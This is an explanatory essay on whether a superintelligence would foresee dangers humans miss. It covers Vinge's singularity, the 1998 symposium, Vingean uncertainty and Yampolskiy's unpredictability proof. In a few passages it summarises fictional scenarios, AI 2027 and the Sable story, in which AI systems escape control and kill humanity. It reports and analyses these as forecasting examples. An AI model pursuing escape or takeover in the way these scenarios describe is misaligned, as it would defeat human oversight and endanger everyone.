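# Would a superintelligent agent foresee and avoid what humans cannot?

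## The question and the assumptions behind it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent that greatly outperforms the best humans in virtually all domains of interest. No existing AI system meets that description, so people who forecast advanced AI have to reason about an agent more capable than themselves. Many of them assume that it would find solutions and notice dangers that humans miss, and that it would avoid those dangers. Someone who assumes this may leave a hard problem for later machines to solve, or may dismiss a catastrophe scenario because the machines in it behave too foolishly to be believable.

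One common form of the argument is that a superintelligence would find a solution where we see none. In 2019 an interviewer asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, how his company planned to earn money. According to Brian Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute, Altman answered that he had no idea. OpenAI had made its investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to give them a return. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has reasoned similarly about AI's energy use. TechSpot reported that he told an audience the world would miss its climate goals anyway, and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem" than constrain AI.

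A second form concerns dangers that we cannot see but a superintelligence would. It appears in online arguments over whether a superintelligence might destroy itself and everyone else through a mistake in some branch of physics that humans have not reached. Some reply that the agent would first simulate the world, building molecules from atoms, cells from molecules and societies from people, and would find the hazard before it used any equipment.

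Another argument is that a superintelligence would surely see this danger, since even we can. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes two AI systems that each resolve, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them. They define bullying slightly differently, and when they meet many years later, their resolutions lock them into all-out war. Kokotajlo expected readers to object that the systems would never be so stupid, since "even I could see that bad outcome coming". He answered that each system gains by binding itself before the others do, and so may bind itself before it is wise enough to foresee this outcome. People often fall back from one form of the argument to another. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about threats from superintelligent agents, relies on artificial superintelligence (ASI) to supply the answer: "Surely,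 the aligned ASI will help us solve this problem".

These arguments need different support. Someone who expects a superintelligence to find a solution unknown to humans needs evidence that one exists, and human ignorance is not such evidence. For example, nobody has built a perpetual motion machine, and more intelligence will not help. The argument from an obvious danger starts from something humans do know and adds only the claim that a smarter agent sees at least as much as they do, so it looks like the safest of the three.

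People who fear superintelligence, like people who trust it, reason that it would foresee what humans cannot. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers, compares humans trying to list what such an agent could do to lions speculating about humans. The lions would never have thought of nuclear weapons. An agent that finds solutions nobody imagined might also find a way past human safeguards.

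### Superintelligence, human-level agents and takeoff

Writers differ on how capable a superintelligence is. *Advanced agent properties*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, uses the word only for an agent that outperforms every human on every cognitive problem. *The Power of Intelligence* goes further and assumes an agent with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large amounts of computing power and memory, limited only by the laws of physics. It also observes that people often assume, without saying so, that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded.

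Under the stricter definition, a superintelligent agent beats every human on every cognitive problem. Spotting hazards is a cognitive problem, so such an agent is better at it by definition, though not necessarily perfect. The looser phrase "virtually all domains" leaves the question open, because an agent could meet that standard and still be no better than people at some task its survival turns out to depend on.

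The definition of superintelligence also includes breadth. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* treats AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind revealed in 2017, as a narrow kind of superintelligence. After less than a day of training, and without studying any human games, AlphaZero decisively beat Stockfish, then the reigning computer chess champion. It can only play board games, so it falls far short of superintelligence in the broad sense. Programs like it are still relevant because they are among the few agents that people can observe greatly outperforming the best humans at something. The essay concludes from them that "superintelligence is not omnipotence".

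A human-level agent performs about as well as a capable person across the same wide range of domains. People are human-level agents, and most of the evidence about how agents with general abilities succeed and fail at foresight comes from them. The label fits AI systems loosely, because a program can do better than every expert at one task and worse than a beginner at another.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence FAQ* illustrates three speeds with invented dates. In the slow takeoff, machines take fifty years to go from as clever as the average person to as clever as Einstein. In the moderate one, they are still less intelligent than a bright adult in late 2065 but far beyond Einstein in 2066. In the fast one, they go from below human level to well above it in days or weeks. The moderate case is modeled on progress in the game of Go.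 As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, but in March 2016 one beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

The speed of takeoff affects the argument about foresight because it determines whether people have years to check what the machines overlook or almost no time at all. At any speed, the agent must survive its own earlier, less capable stages, when it may make some of its most consequential choices. Whatever agents exist during takeoff must handle the problems that become urgent then. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the challenges of an intelligence explosion, including new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that rely on AI, cannot always be delegated to future AI systems.

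### What humans can predict, and what the agent can predict

Discussions of superintelligence often conflate how well humans can predict the agent with how well the agent can predict the world.

Chess is again the usual illustration for predicting the agent. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a person playing Stockfish cannot say which moves it will make but can say with confidence that it will win. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more pessimistic. They hold that predicting what AI systems will do is a more fundamental problem for AI safety than alignment, and that it may have no solution. Some forecasters go further and treat everything after takeoff as unpredictable.

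Humans' inability to predict a superintelligent agent does not settle what the agent itself can foresee. A beginner who cannot guess a grandmaster's next move cannot infer from this whether the grandmaster can forecast next month's weather. Likewise, a superintelligence could be beyond our understanding and still fail. Showing that it would not fail requires facts about the agent and the world it acts in, and humans can sometimes know such facts without following the agent's thoughts. For example, a physicist baffled by the agent's reasoning could still say that present physics gives it no method for predicting when a particular radioactive atom will decay.

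### Four conditions for avoiding an outcome

Scholars have applied the argument from obvious danger to human societies, where it can be checked against the historical record. The historian Joseph Tainter doubted that ancient societies had collapsed through mismanaging their environment. He reasoned that their administrators would have seen a resource running down, and that it was most reasonable to assume they then took rational steps. Diamond (2003), in *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, quoted this reasoning and replied that societies had made exactly such mistakes. He listed four ways a group can go wrong: it may fail to anticipate a problem, fail to perceive it once it arrives, fail to try to solve it, or try and fail.

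A similar breakdown works for a single agent. Before it avoids an outcome, four conditions must all hold:

1. The agent foresees the outcome.
2. It counts the outcome as bad by its own goals.
3. It has a means of avoiding the outcome.
4. Other agents do not make avoidance too costly.

A woman owns the top flat in a building of six, and the roof will give way next winter and ruin her ceiling. She might fail to prevent this for several reasons. The rot may be hidden under the insulation, so she does not see the damage coming, although she would hate it, could afford the repair and has neighbours who would gladly share the bill. She may know about the rot but have arranged to sell in the autumn, so she has no reason of her own to act. She may know and plan to stay, but no roofer in the district is free before spring. Or a roofer may be free, but the other five owners, who hold the roof in common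 with her, refuse to pay. She could pay the whole bill herself, but that would cost more than a new ceiling, so she accepts the damage.

Diamond's examples show the same failures on a larger scale. Norwegian settlers in Iceland cleared the forest as they had at home, where heavy clay soil stays in place. Icelandic soil was light volcanic ash, and within a few generations half of the topsoil had gone into the sea. Montana's mining companies could foresee the mess they would leave, but the cost fell on other people, so after the state passed a clean-up law in 1971, they extracted the ore and declared bankruptcy before the clean-up was due. Montanans want to get rid of leafy spurge, an introduced weed, but its roots go down twenty feet and they have no affordable way to kill it. In an unregulated fishery, each crew can correctly reason that other boats will catch any fish it spares.

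Some of Diamond's cases fit the four conditions less neatly. Poor fishermen on tropical reefs use dynamite and cyanide, knowing that they are destroying their future livelihood, because their children need food today. They consider losing the reef bad but hunger worse. An agent must therefore consider an outcome bad enough to accept the sacrifices needed to avoid it. Diamond also describes surveys of people who live below a high dam. Worry about a burst rises closer to the dam, then falls to zero in the last few miles, which he attributes to denial. The four conditions presuppose an agent that acts on what it knows, and for such an agent they are nearly sufficient as well as necessary.

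The popular arguments look incomplete against this list. The appeal to an unknown solution is about means, and both appeals to danger are about foresight. All three leave out the agent's goals and the actions of others, even though a superintelligence might have goals quite unlike human ones and might share the world with rivals of similar ability.

Researchers who study conflict between AI systems have had to deal with both gaps. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* considers wars between AGIs, or artificial general intelligences, that humans would regard as costly. If the systems fail to avoid such a war, either they do not regard it as costly themselves, or they are capable enough to fight it but not to avoid it. The second possibility is more puzzling. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, asks why intelligent and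 rational agents would ever act in a way that leaves all of them worse off than they could have been.

### What "reliably" requires

Avoiding every fatal mistake is much harder than avoiding one, because the agent has to meet all four conditions every time. Skill at hard tasks does not guarantee that it will. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders made this point about language models in an article that Willison (2025) excerpted. A business that relies on a model needs more than evidence that the model understands what makes a product profitable: "you need to be sure it won't forget what money is". They were writing about the models of early 2025, but the same reasoning applies to any agent, because its best performance is a poor guide to how often it makes mistakes.

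Small failure rates add up quickly. Suppose that an agent faces 100 independent dangers, that it has a 99% chance of avoiding each, and that a single failure is fatal. Its chance of avoiding all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Its chance of surviving falls below 50% at the 69th danger. To have a 99% chance of avoiding all 100, it would need about a 99.99% chance of avoiding each one.

The true chance of avoiding every danger could be higher than 37%. Few dangers may be fatal. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error, which he repaired, and humans have remained dominant over chimpanzees despite mistakes of that sort. The dangers also may not be independent. If one blind spot causes all of an agent's failures, they happen together or not at all, and in the extreme case the chance of avoiding every danger is 99%.

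The agent may also improve. If its chance of failing is 1% at the first danger and halves at each one after that, its chance of avoiding all of them stays near 98% however many there are. This is the most favourable case for the assumption that a superintelligence would avoid disaster, and it depends on the dangers getting no harder as the agent gets better. If the agent keeps taking on more ambitious projects, or its rivals improve as fast as it does, its chance of failing at each danger could stay at 1% for a long time.

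## The claim that nothing can be forecast once superintelligence exists

Some forecasters hold that humans can know nothing about the world once a superintelligence exists. If they are right, nobody can estimate how often such an agent would fail, and there is no more reason to believe it would avoid disaster than to believe it would stumble into one. The claim comes mainly from Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and mathematician at San Diego State University. He first ran into the problem while trying to write a story, and he later stated the claim in several versions, some stronger than others.

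### From a rejected story to the 1993 essay

In 1966 the magazine *Analog* published Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee that gains great intelligence through a link to a computer. Vinge never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human to get the same boost. In his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, he recalled that he once tried "something similar" and that John Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, turned it down. *Vinge law*, a short article on characters who are cleverer than their authors, quotes the start of Campbell's letter: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

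Vinge concluded from this that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He also argued more broadly that when straightforward extrapolation leads to minds greater than our own, history reaches "a kind of singularity", where extrapolation breaks down and new models must take over. His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) follows his own advice to writers. According to the SF Encyclopedia, its characters pass through suspended time and skip the period in which the Singularity apparently happened.

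Campbell's objection is sound, but it applies to novelists, who must write what the genius says and does in each scene. Nobody can do that convincingly without being about as clever as the character. A forecaster doesn't have to supply those details. Arbital uses the same passage from Vinge to introduce Vingean uncertainty, which means being unsure of a smarter agent's actions while being fairly sure of their result.

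The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction traces this use of "singularity" to a short piece Vinge wrote for *Omni* in 1983. In it, he called the coming transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He added that an author setting a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough to keep the world intelligible.

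Vinge (1993) gave the fullest statement of this claim ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He described the Singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This is stronger than the remark in his story collection, where he had called for new models. *Technological Singularity* (1993), a revised version of the essay, softens the claim by changing "our models" to "our old models".

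Vinge used the image of "an opaque wall across the future" to describe what writers of technically careful science fiction felt when they could extrapolate no further. Neither version of the essay contains the phrase "event horizon", though people often report that it compares the Singularity to one.

The two terms from physics suggest different limits. No signal can escape from inside a black hole's event horizon, so an observer who stays outside can never learn what happens within. A singularity is a place where a theory's equations stop giving usable answers. Vinge later explained that he had borrowed the idea of a singularity, as a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. Someone might still find that better description.

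Vinge also made forecasts about the world after the Singularity. He thought human extinction was possible. He expected superhuman entities to communicate at bandwidths far above speech or writing, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He also thought machines of roughly human ability would still find work. He said he had only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or two after the Singularity. But he urged people to use their freedom to "establish initial conditions" that would make the outcome less hostile. That advice makes sense only if people can tell, at least roughly, which initial conditions lead to better outcomes.

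The essay distinguishes two sources of difficulty, weak and strong superhumanity. Weak superhumanity is a human-equivalent mind running very fast. At a million times human speed, it would live through a year in about half a minute, and some 19,000 years in a week. Strong superhumanity is a difference in kind. Vinge illustrated it with a dog's mind, which would probably never reach a human insight even if it were sped through a thousand years of thought. An author can fake the weak sort by spending months on a puzzle that a character solves in seconds, but Campbell said nobody could write the strong sort.

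### The Zones of Thought

Vinge got around Campbell's ban in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), a novel in which the laws of nature limit intelligence differently in different parts of the galaxy. Minds near the galactic centre can barely think. Earth is farther out, in the Slow Zone, where nothing travels faster than light and machines never surpass people. Vinge described technical progress there as levelling off after a few hundred years, so that the inhabitants look back on our time as an "era of failed dreams".

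The region outside the Slow Zone is called the Beyond, where ships can travel faster than light and machines are far more capable. Its civilisations are strange but understandable. In an online discussion preserved by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Damien Sullivan said that the High Beyond makes goods that people in the Lower Beyond may understand but cannot produce, and trades them for raw materials and art.

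The unfathomable minds, called Powers, live farther out, in the Transcend. Using "the Beyond" as a label for the period after superintelligence exists, which some people treat as closed to human forecasting, therefore reverses the novel's geography. The label is also less apt because Vinge's characters do make forecasts about the Powers. They expect most Powers to ignore lesser creatures and to vanish before long, and they are usually right. The plot follows from an exception, a malign Power that human researchers wake while exploring an ancient archive.

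### The 1998 symposium

By the late 1990s people had discussed the Singularity in thousands of conversations, but the economist Robin Hanson thought few of them stayed on one point long enough to examine it. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and the discussion then moved to a public mailing list for two weeks in September 1998.

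The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that people were using one word for three separate claims, that progress would become almost vertical, that superintelligence would appear, and that the aftermath would be unpredictable. He doubted the third claim even if the other two were true. He took it to mean that nothing at all could be known about the aftermath. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, because nobody could predict the effects of present actions.

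As a counterexample, Bostrom predicted with reasonable confidence that a superintelligence would colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents, he expected economic rationality to make some of their behaviour predictable too. He also sketched a "track hypothesis", which holds that a technologically mature agent can reshape the world to suit its values, so the world after superintelligence should settle into whichever state those values favour most. A forecaster who knew that the agent wanted only to turn matter into park benches would know a great deal about the future, even without understanding any of its engineering. Bostrom admitted that we might know a value and still be unable to work out which physical arrangement satisfies it best, or to imagine what living in it would be like.

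The colonisation forecast is less secure than Bostrom suggested. It assumes an agent with a use for distant resources, and most of Vinge's Powers turn inward and stay where they are. An argument from selection would strengthen the forecast. If many agents exist and only a few expand, those few will come to hold most of the territory, whatever the others prefer. Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the discussion, credited Hanson with reasoning from selection and evolution, and thought this might be the kind of simple conclusion humans could still reach about posthumans. The argument would fail, however, if a single agent controlled everything and chose not to expand.

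Hanson's written comment drew on economics and the sciences of mind. Vinge had compared humans facing posthumans to goldfish facing humans. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and can describe many kinds of minds more capable than their own. He thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than ending abruptly.

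His economic argument was that making workers cleverer raises output once but does not by itself make it grow faster from then on. People also tend to find the easiest improvements first. Computers had made chip designers more productive for decades, but chip progress had not accelerated, because the design problems had also become harder.

The physicist Michael Nielsen looked for forecasts that would hold whatever a superintelligent agent wanted. Relativity gives strong reasons to think that no agent will signal faster than light. Under quantum mechanics, no machine can copy unknown quantum states, and computer scientists have proved that certain problems have no efficient solution. Nielsen also pointed out that prediction does not require certainty. Anyone following the American presidential election of 1996 could give Bill Clinton a very high chance of winning without being sure that he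 would.

Finney took up the popular comparison between humans and insects and asked what insects can predict. A butterfly doesn't know what a human is, but it avoids large animals, and this crude model works because humans sometimes try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches do even better and thrive on or near people. Finney concluded that we may be as ants to a superintelligence and still predict some of its behaviour, "just as ants are able to do with humans". The analogy is incomplete, because natural selection fitted insects to their surroundings over many generations, eliminating countless insects that got it wrong, whereas people facing the first superintelligence would have no such history. Finney did not mention this difference.

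Vinge softened his position to what he called the mild form of his claim, which he thought still very credible: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress went on for a few more years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He still had an intuition in favour of the strong form but admitted that he had no decisive argument for it. He also said that a more level-headed view had come to seem increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. On that view, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, but the rest of the mind would supply it with extraordinarily good intuition.

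Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, replied that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. He said the real dispute was about how soon the change would come. Most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might become very hard to imagine over a billion years, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, later wrote that his two claims left the form of the posthuman world "not at all specified or restricted", and added that he enjoyed speculating about it. Hanson, exasperated, took him to mean little more than that big changes will come when superhumans do. If "unknowable" means only "less understandable", forecasters should be less confident but have no reason to stop forecasting.

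### Four claims of different strength

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg later listed nine meanings of "singularity". He classified Vinge's essay under "prediction horizon" but noted that the essay uses several meanings. People who invoke a prediction horizon may mean at least four different things.

People who make this claim may mean that nobody can know anything about the world after superintelligence. A single well-founded forecast refutes this, and the physical limits Nielsen describes support several, such as the forecast that nothing will travel faster than light. A defender can answer that a superintelligence might overturn our physics, but we should doubt that forecast only as much as we doubt relativity, which is not much. Bostrom's point about planning does not refute the claim, since an unwelcome claim can still be true. It does show that nobody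 can consistently hold the claim and also recommend steps towards a good outcome, as Vinge did. For the same reason, nobody can appeal to total ignorance and then add that a superintelligence would surely notice every danger. Critics say such claims cannot be tested, but this one conflicts with forecasts that most of its adherents already make.

A more modest claim is that the details cannot be forecast. None of the objections from 1998 refutes this, and Bostrom and Finney both granted it. In a sufficiently complicated domain, it follows from Vinge's principle that a less capable agent cannot predict exactly what a more capable one will do. Much can still be forecast without the details, just as an insurer can set workable premiums without knowing which houses will burn next year. But insurers have records of past fires, and nobody has records of past superintelligences. Forecasts about superintelligence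 must therefore rest on general arguments about physics, goals and competition, and they deserve less confidence than actuarial tables.

Michael Lorrey, who spoke of an "event horizon" in the mailing-list debate, made a different kind of claim. He thought of the Singularity as the limit of how far an observer can see. As people become more capable they see farther, so the limit recedes and they never reach it. He suggested that for some people alive in 1998, the civilisation of the internet already lay beyond it.

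Vinge (1998), in another *Singularity* post, agreed that a person who became greater than human would see a horizon, but he preferred his own word for two reasons. First, he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, which a flexible mind could not simply absorb as it had earlier technologies. Second, "horizon" implies that the same person travels towards it, but someone so transformed might be related to the original person only as a child is to an embryo.

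Arguments about physical limits and ants do not bear on Lorrey's claim, because he never said that knowledge was impossible. The claim's weakness is that the horizon recedes only for observers who improve. Someone who stays an ordinary human, or who lives through a takeoff lasting days, gains little from knowing that an enhanced person would have understood. The claim is more useful in a slow takeoff, because forecasters could expect to see farther each year, and a question that looks hopeless today might be worth asking again later.

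Finally, people may mean that events will move too fast to follow, even though each step would make sense to someone with time to study it. This version of the claim fits weak superhumanity, and it is the only version against which the economic objections are strong. Max More argued that even a superintelligence would need money, cooperation and the results of experiments, and would have to work at the pace of slower organisations. Hanson estimated that if computers came to dominate the economy and computing power kept growing at its current rate, the economy might double every two years. That would be very fast by historical standards, but people could still follow events.

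These objections do not rule out faster change. Hanson had noted that processors had sped up greatly over a century without much effect on the rate of progress, and Finney answered that total computing power might still have been too small to matter. But even if the change comes too fast to follow, it can still be possible to forecast its effects. An engineer who knows a building can predict which wall will give way in a gas explosion, even though no one can follow the explosion while it happens.

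### How recent scenarios treat the period

*AI 2027*, the best-known recent scenario, continues well past the arrival of superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published it in April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, a fictional American company automates its own AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows within months. The scenario has two endings. In one, the company races ahead with an AI it has reason to distrust, and in 2030 the AI systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons and then expand into space. In the other, the company pauses and rebuilds its AI in a form its staff can check, and by 2030 people are beginning to settle the solar system.

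AI 2027 calls its task of predicting how superhuman AI would go impossible and compares it to predicting the course of a third world war, but considers the attempt worthwhile for the same reason that armies rehearse wars they cannot predict. It also states that its evidence is weaker after 2026. Up to the end of that year, the forecast could extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research in the scenario, and those trends stop being a reliable guide. Confidence therefore drops before superintelligence arrives, more because of the speed of change than because the minds involved are strange.

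They still felt able to predict roughly the same things Bostrom had proposed. The endings differ mainly because the AI systems in them have different goals, and the plot depends on rivalry between states and on how fast factories can build robots. The technical discoveries are described only vaguely, as Campbell would have advised.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model, which estimates when AI will automate coding and then research, and how quickly capabilities will grow from there. The last milestone it dates is superintelligence. Its inputs are quantities such as computing power and research effort, which aren't enough to predict what a superintelligence would then do. To predict that, a forecaster has to add assumptions about goals and politics, as the group's earlier *AI 2027* did.

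In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable that escapes control and eventually wipes out humanity. They present the events as one invented example among many and predict only the ending. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the steps leading to it, as in a chess game against Stockfish, an example they use on the book's website. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) instead identifies decisions people will have to make around the transition, including who may claim resources in space and how to treat digital minds.

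All of these writers reject the claim of total ignorance, and most of them accept that the details can't be predicted. *AI 2027* is the most open to criticism, because it gives details anyway. Its account of 2030 reads as smoothly as its account of 2026, so a reader can easily forget that the later years have much less evidence behind them. Its extinction ending also requires a capable AI with goals that human survival obstructs, and the argument for expecting such goals has to come from outside the story.

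## Predicting what a smarter agent achieves without predicting what it does

A forecaster may be able to predict what a superintelligence will achieve without being able to predict what it will do. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that was the first machine to beat a reigning world chess champion in a match. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) reports that Garry Kasparov beat it 4–2 in 1996 and lost the rematch 3.5–2.5 in 1997. Deep Blue's engineers could not have played that well themselves.

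### Vinge's principle

Vinge's principle is that nobody can predict the exact actions of a more capable agent in a complicated enough domain. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* supports this with the example of Deep Blue. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in any position, you could make the same moves against Kasparov and play as well as Deep Blue. You cannot play that well, so you cannot predict all its moves. When Deep Blue's programmers built something that played better than they did, they also gave up the ability to predict its moves without a machine's help.

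The argument applies only in domains where the weaker agent cannot find perfect play. In tic-tac-toe, for example, anyone who has learned the basic strategy plays perfectly, so no opponent can play better.

### Vingean uncertainty

Deep Blue's programmers built it to choose moves that led towards winning positions, so they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves. This is called Vingean uncertainty. As a chess program improves, a human observer becomes less able to guess its next move and more confident that it will win.

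Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) asks what it means for a weak player to believe that Kasparov is better than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. The weak player cannot tell the two apart by their moves and would guess the same move for either in any position. The belief changes only the player's forecast of the result, giving a higher probability to Kasparov winning. A run of losses for Kasparov would show the belief to be wrong, so the belief has content even though it predicts no moves.

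Yudkowsky's other example is a drive to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict whether the friend driving will turn left or right at the next junction, but confidently predicts that they will reach the airport. The passenger doesn't need to know where the drive began. Most forecasts start from the present state and work forward step by step, but this one skips the intermediate steps.

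Some readers objected that people can also predict the outcome of unintelligent processes without predicting the steps. One wrote that a pinball's path is hard to calculate, but everybody knows that it ends in the hole at the bottom. In *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later thread about the same essay, another reader pointed out that nobody can predict a single coin toss, yet a long series comes out close to half heads.

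The best answer in the original discussion was that the pinball's final position follows from its individual bounces. Given the chance of a left or right bounce at each bumper, an observer can work out that the ball reaches the bottom without supposing that it is trying to. The same holds for the coin. But guesses about Kasparov's individual moves are not enough to predict that he wins. The observer must also know that he is trying to win. Another way to test whether something is pursuing a goal is to block its path. A driver who meets a closed road takes another one, whereas a pinball stops somewhere else if the hole is blocked.

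Another reader found none of this strange, because a thermostat is predictable in the same way. Its owner can predict the temperature of the room without predicting when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. This comparison seems right, and it makes Vingean uncertainty less mysterious. The result is predictable because the system selects its actions to produce it, although people know exactly how a thermostat does this and don't know exactly how Kasparov does.

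### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital uses an imaginary player to show exactly how predicting moves differs from predicting results. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move. The observer knows very little chess, so when Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, each gets 5%. Deep Blue will make exactly one of the 20 moves, so these probabilities are well calibrated, which means that events given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time.

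The imaginary player, RandomBlue, picks each move at random, using the probabilities the observer assigns to Deep Blue's moves. In this position, it plays each of the 20 moves with a 5% chance. The observer therefore has the same beliefs about both players' next moves. But the observer expects Deep Blue to beat nearly any human and RandomBlue to lose to any competent one, because RandomBlue will give away its queen whenever it happens to pick a move that does so.

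This looks contradictory because a chess game consists only of moves. If the two players have the same probabilities for each move, it seems they should have the same chance of winning.

An observer can predict how well someone will do on an exam without being able to predict their answers. Suppose the observer reads no Hungarian and is looking at a multiple-choice exam in Hungarian, with 40 questions and 20 options for each. A professor of the subject will take the exam, and so will a man who picks his answers at random. For every question, the observer gives each option a 5% chance of being the professor's answer and a 5% chance of being the other man's. Yet the observer expects the professor to get nearly all 40 right and the other man to get about two. These beliefs are consistent because the score depends on how well the answers match the key. The observer has not seen the key but believes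 nearly all of the professor's answers will match it.

In chess the good moves correspond to the key, but they follow from rules the observer already knows. A reasoner who could work out every consequence of what it knew, an ability called logical omniscience, would know the best move in each position and would not have given all 20 moves the same 5%. It could also multiply the observer's probabilities along every possible line of play and add up the lines that win, and it would get the same total for Deep Blue as for RandomBlue.

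No human can do that sum. With 20 options a turn, five moves by each side already produce about ten trillion lines of play. So the observer instead estimates the result from Deep Blue's record and its practice of picking moves that tend to win. If someone could finish the sum, the two estimates would differ, and the observer would have to give up the flat 5%. Until then, the observer can reasonably hold both, because no calculation the observer can do would show which of the 5% figures to change.

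No move on the flat list can surprise the observer, since all are equally expected. Suppose the observer learns some chess and makes an uneven list, with 40% for recapturing after losing a knight and 1% for moving a rook into the corner. Deep Blue moves the rook. The program estimates how good each legal move is and plays the one with the highest estimate, so the observer now knows that it rated the rook move above all 19 alternatives, including the recapture. The recapture may have been worse than it looked, but the rook move most likely has some merit that the observer missed, which would make Deep Blue's chances better than they seemed before the move.

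If RandomBlue makes the same rook move, the observer has no reason to think better of the move, because RandomBlue picked it by lottery without regard to its quality. RandomBlue is a knight down and has probably wasted a turn, so its chances are worse than they seemed.

Observers will take Deep Blue's surprising rook move for a good one only if they believe the program is working properly and plays better than they do. A grandmaster who saw a beginner's program make the same move would take it for a blunder, and would usually be right.

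### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the copying argument into a proof about superintelligence. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its ultimate goals. He assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction. Set out premise by premise, the proof runs:

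1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Whoever can predict its decisions can make the same decisions.
3. Whoever can make the same decisions is as smart as it is.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.

The person would then be both as smart as the superintelligence and less smart, so nobody can predict its decisions accurately.

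Someone who predicts a decision can make the same one only if the prediction arrives in time. The claim that making the same decisions requires being as smart as the agent being predicted is more doubtful. A player who cheats at chess with an engine hidden in his shoe makes the same decisions as the engine without getting any better at chess.

The cheat shows that the proof does not cover prediction with a machine's help. Someone who runs a copy of Deep Blue knows its moves in advance without becoming a stronger player. Arbital allows for this by saying that the builder of a superhuman chess program gives up predicting its moves "without machine aid". A reader of that article asked whether a person could carry out Deep Blue's computations on paper. In principle a person could, but the reader conceded that it would take too long to be feasible. If a program examined 100 million positions a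 second, a person checking one position a second without sleeping would need more than three years to reproduce one second of its work.

So the proof leaves open prediction by a person with enough time or a good enough machine. This may be of little use for a superintelligence. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a system able to model an advanced AI closely enough to control it would be about as complex as that AI and might need predicting just as much, in which case building it would recreate the risk it was meant to remove.

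The proof also allows for predicting some decisions. When one chess player takes a queen and the other has only one way to recapture, a beginner can predict the reply as well as a champion can. The proof reaches a contradiction only if the predictor is right about practically all decisions, because someone who foresees four in five of an engine's moves and blunders on the fifth will still lose to it.

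Researchers who look for cheating in chess have to allow for such moves. They count how often a player chooses the move that an engine ranks first. *Four Data Science Curveballs*, a set of slides from the University at Buffalo, uses this count to measure human play while describing engines as vastly stronger than all human players. The measure would be useless if unaided humans never chose the engine's move. Honest players also find moves that clearly stand out, and *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, another talk from the same university, adds that matching the engine on such a move is much less significant than matching it when many moves are nearly equal.

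Classes of decisions are easier to predict than individual ones. An observer can be nearly certain that Deep Blue will not give away its queen for nothing. This prediction rules out a few moves but does not help the observer choose among the rest, so it does not make the observer a strong player or conflict with the proof.

Yampolskiy concedes most of this. He writes that unpredictability does not rule out better-than-random statistical analysis, and he cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to simple rules. Some of these grids have to be run to learn exactly what they will do, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found that a description that leaves out the small details could still be predictable.

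He nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. That does not follow from the proof. A chess program that can only make legal moves is unpredictable but harmless, because no legal move hurts anyone. He would also have to show that some of the unpredictable actions are harmful.

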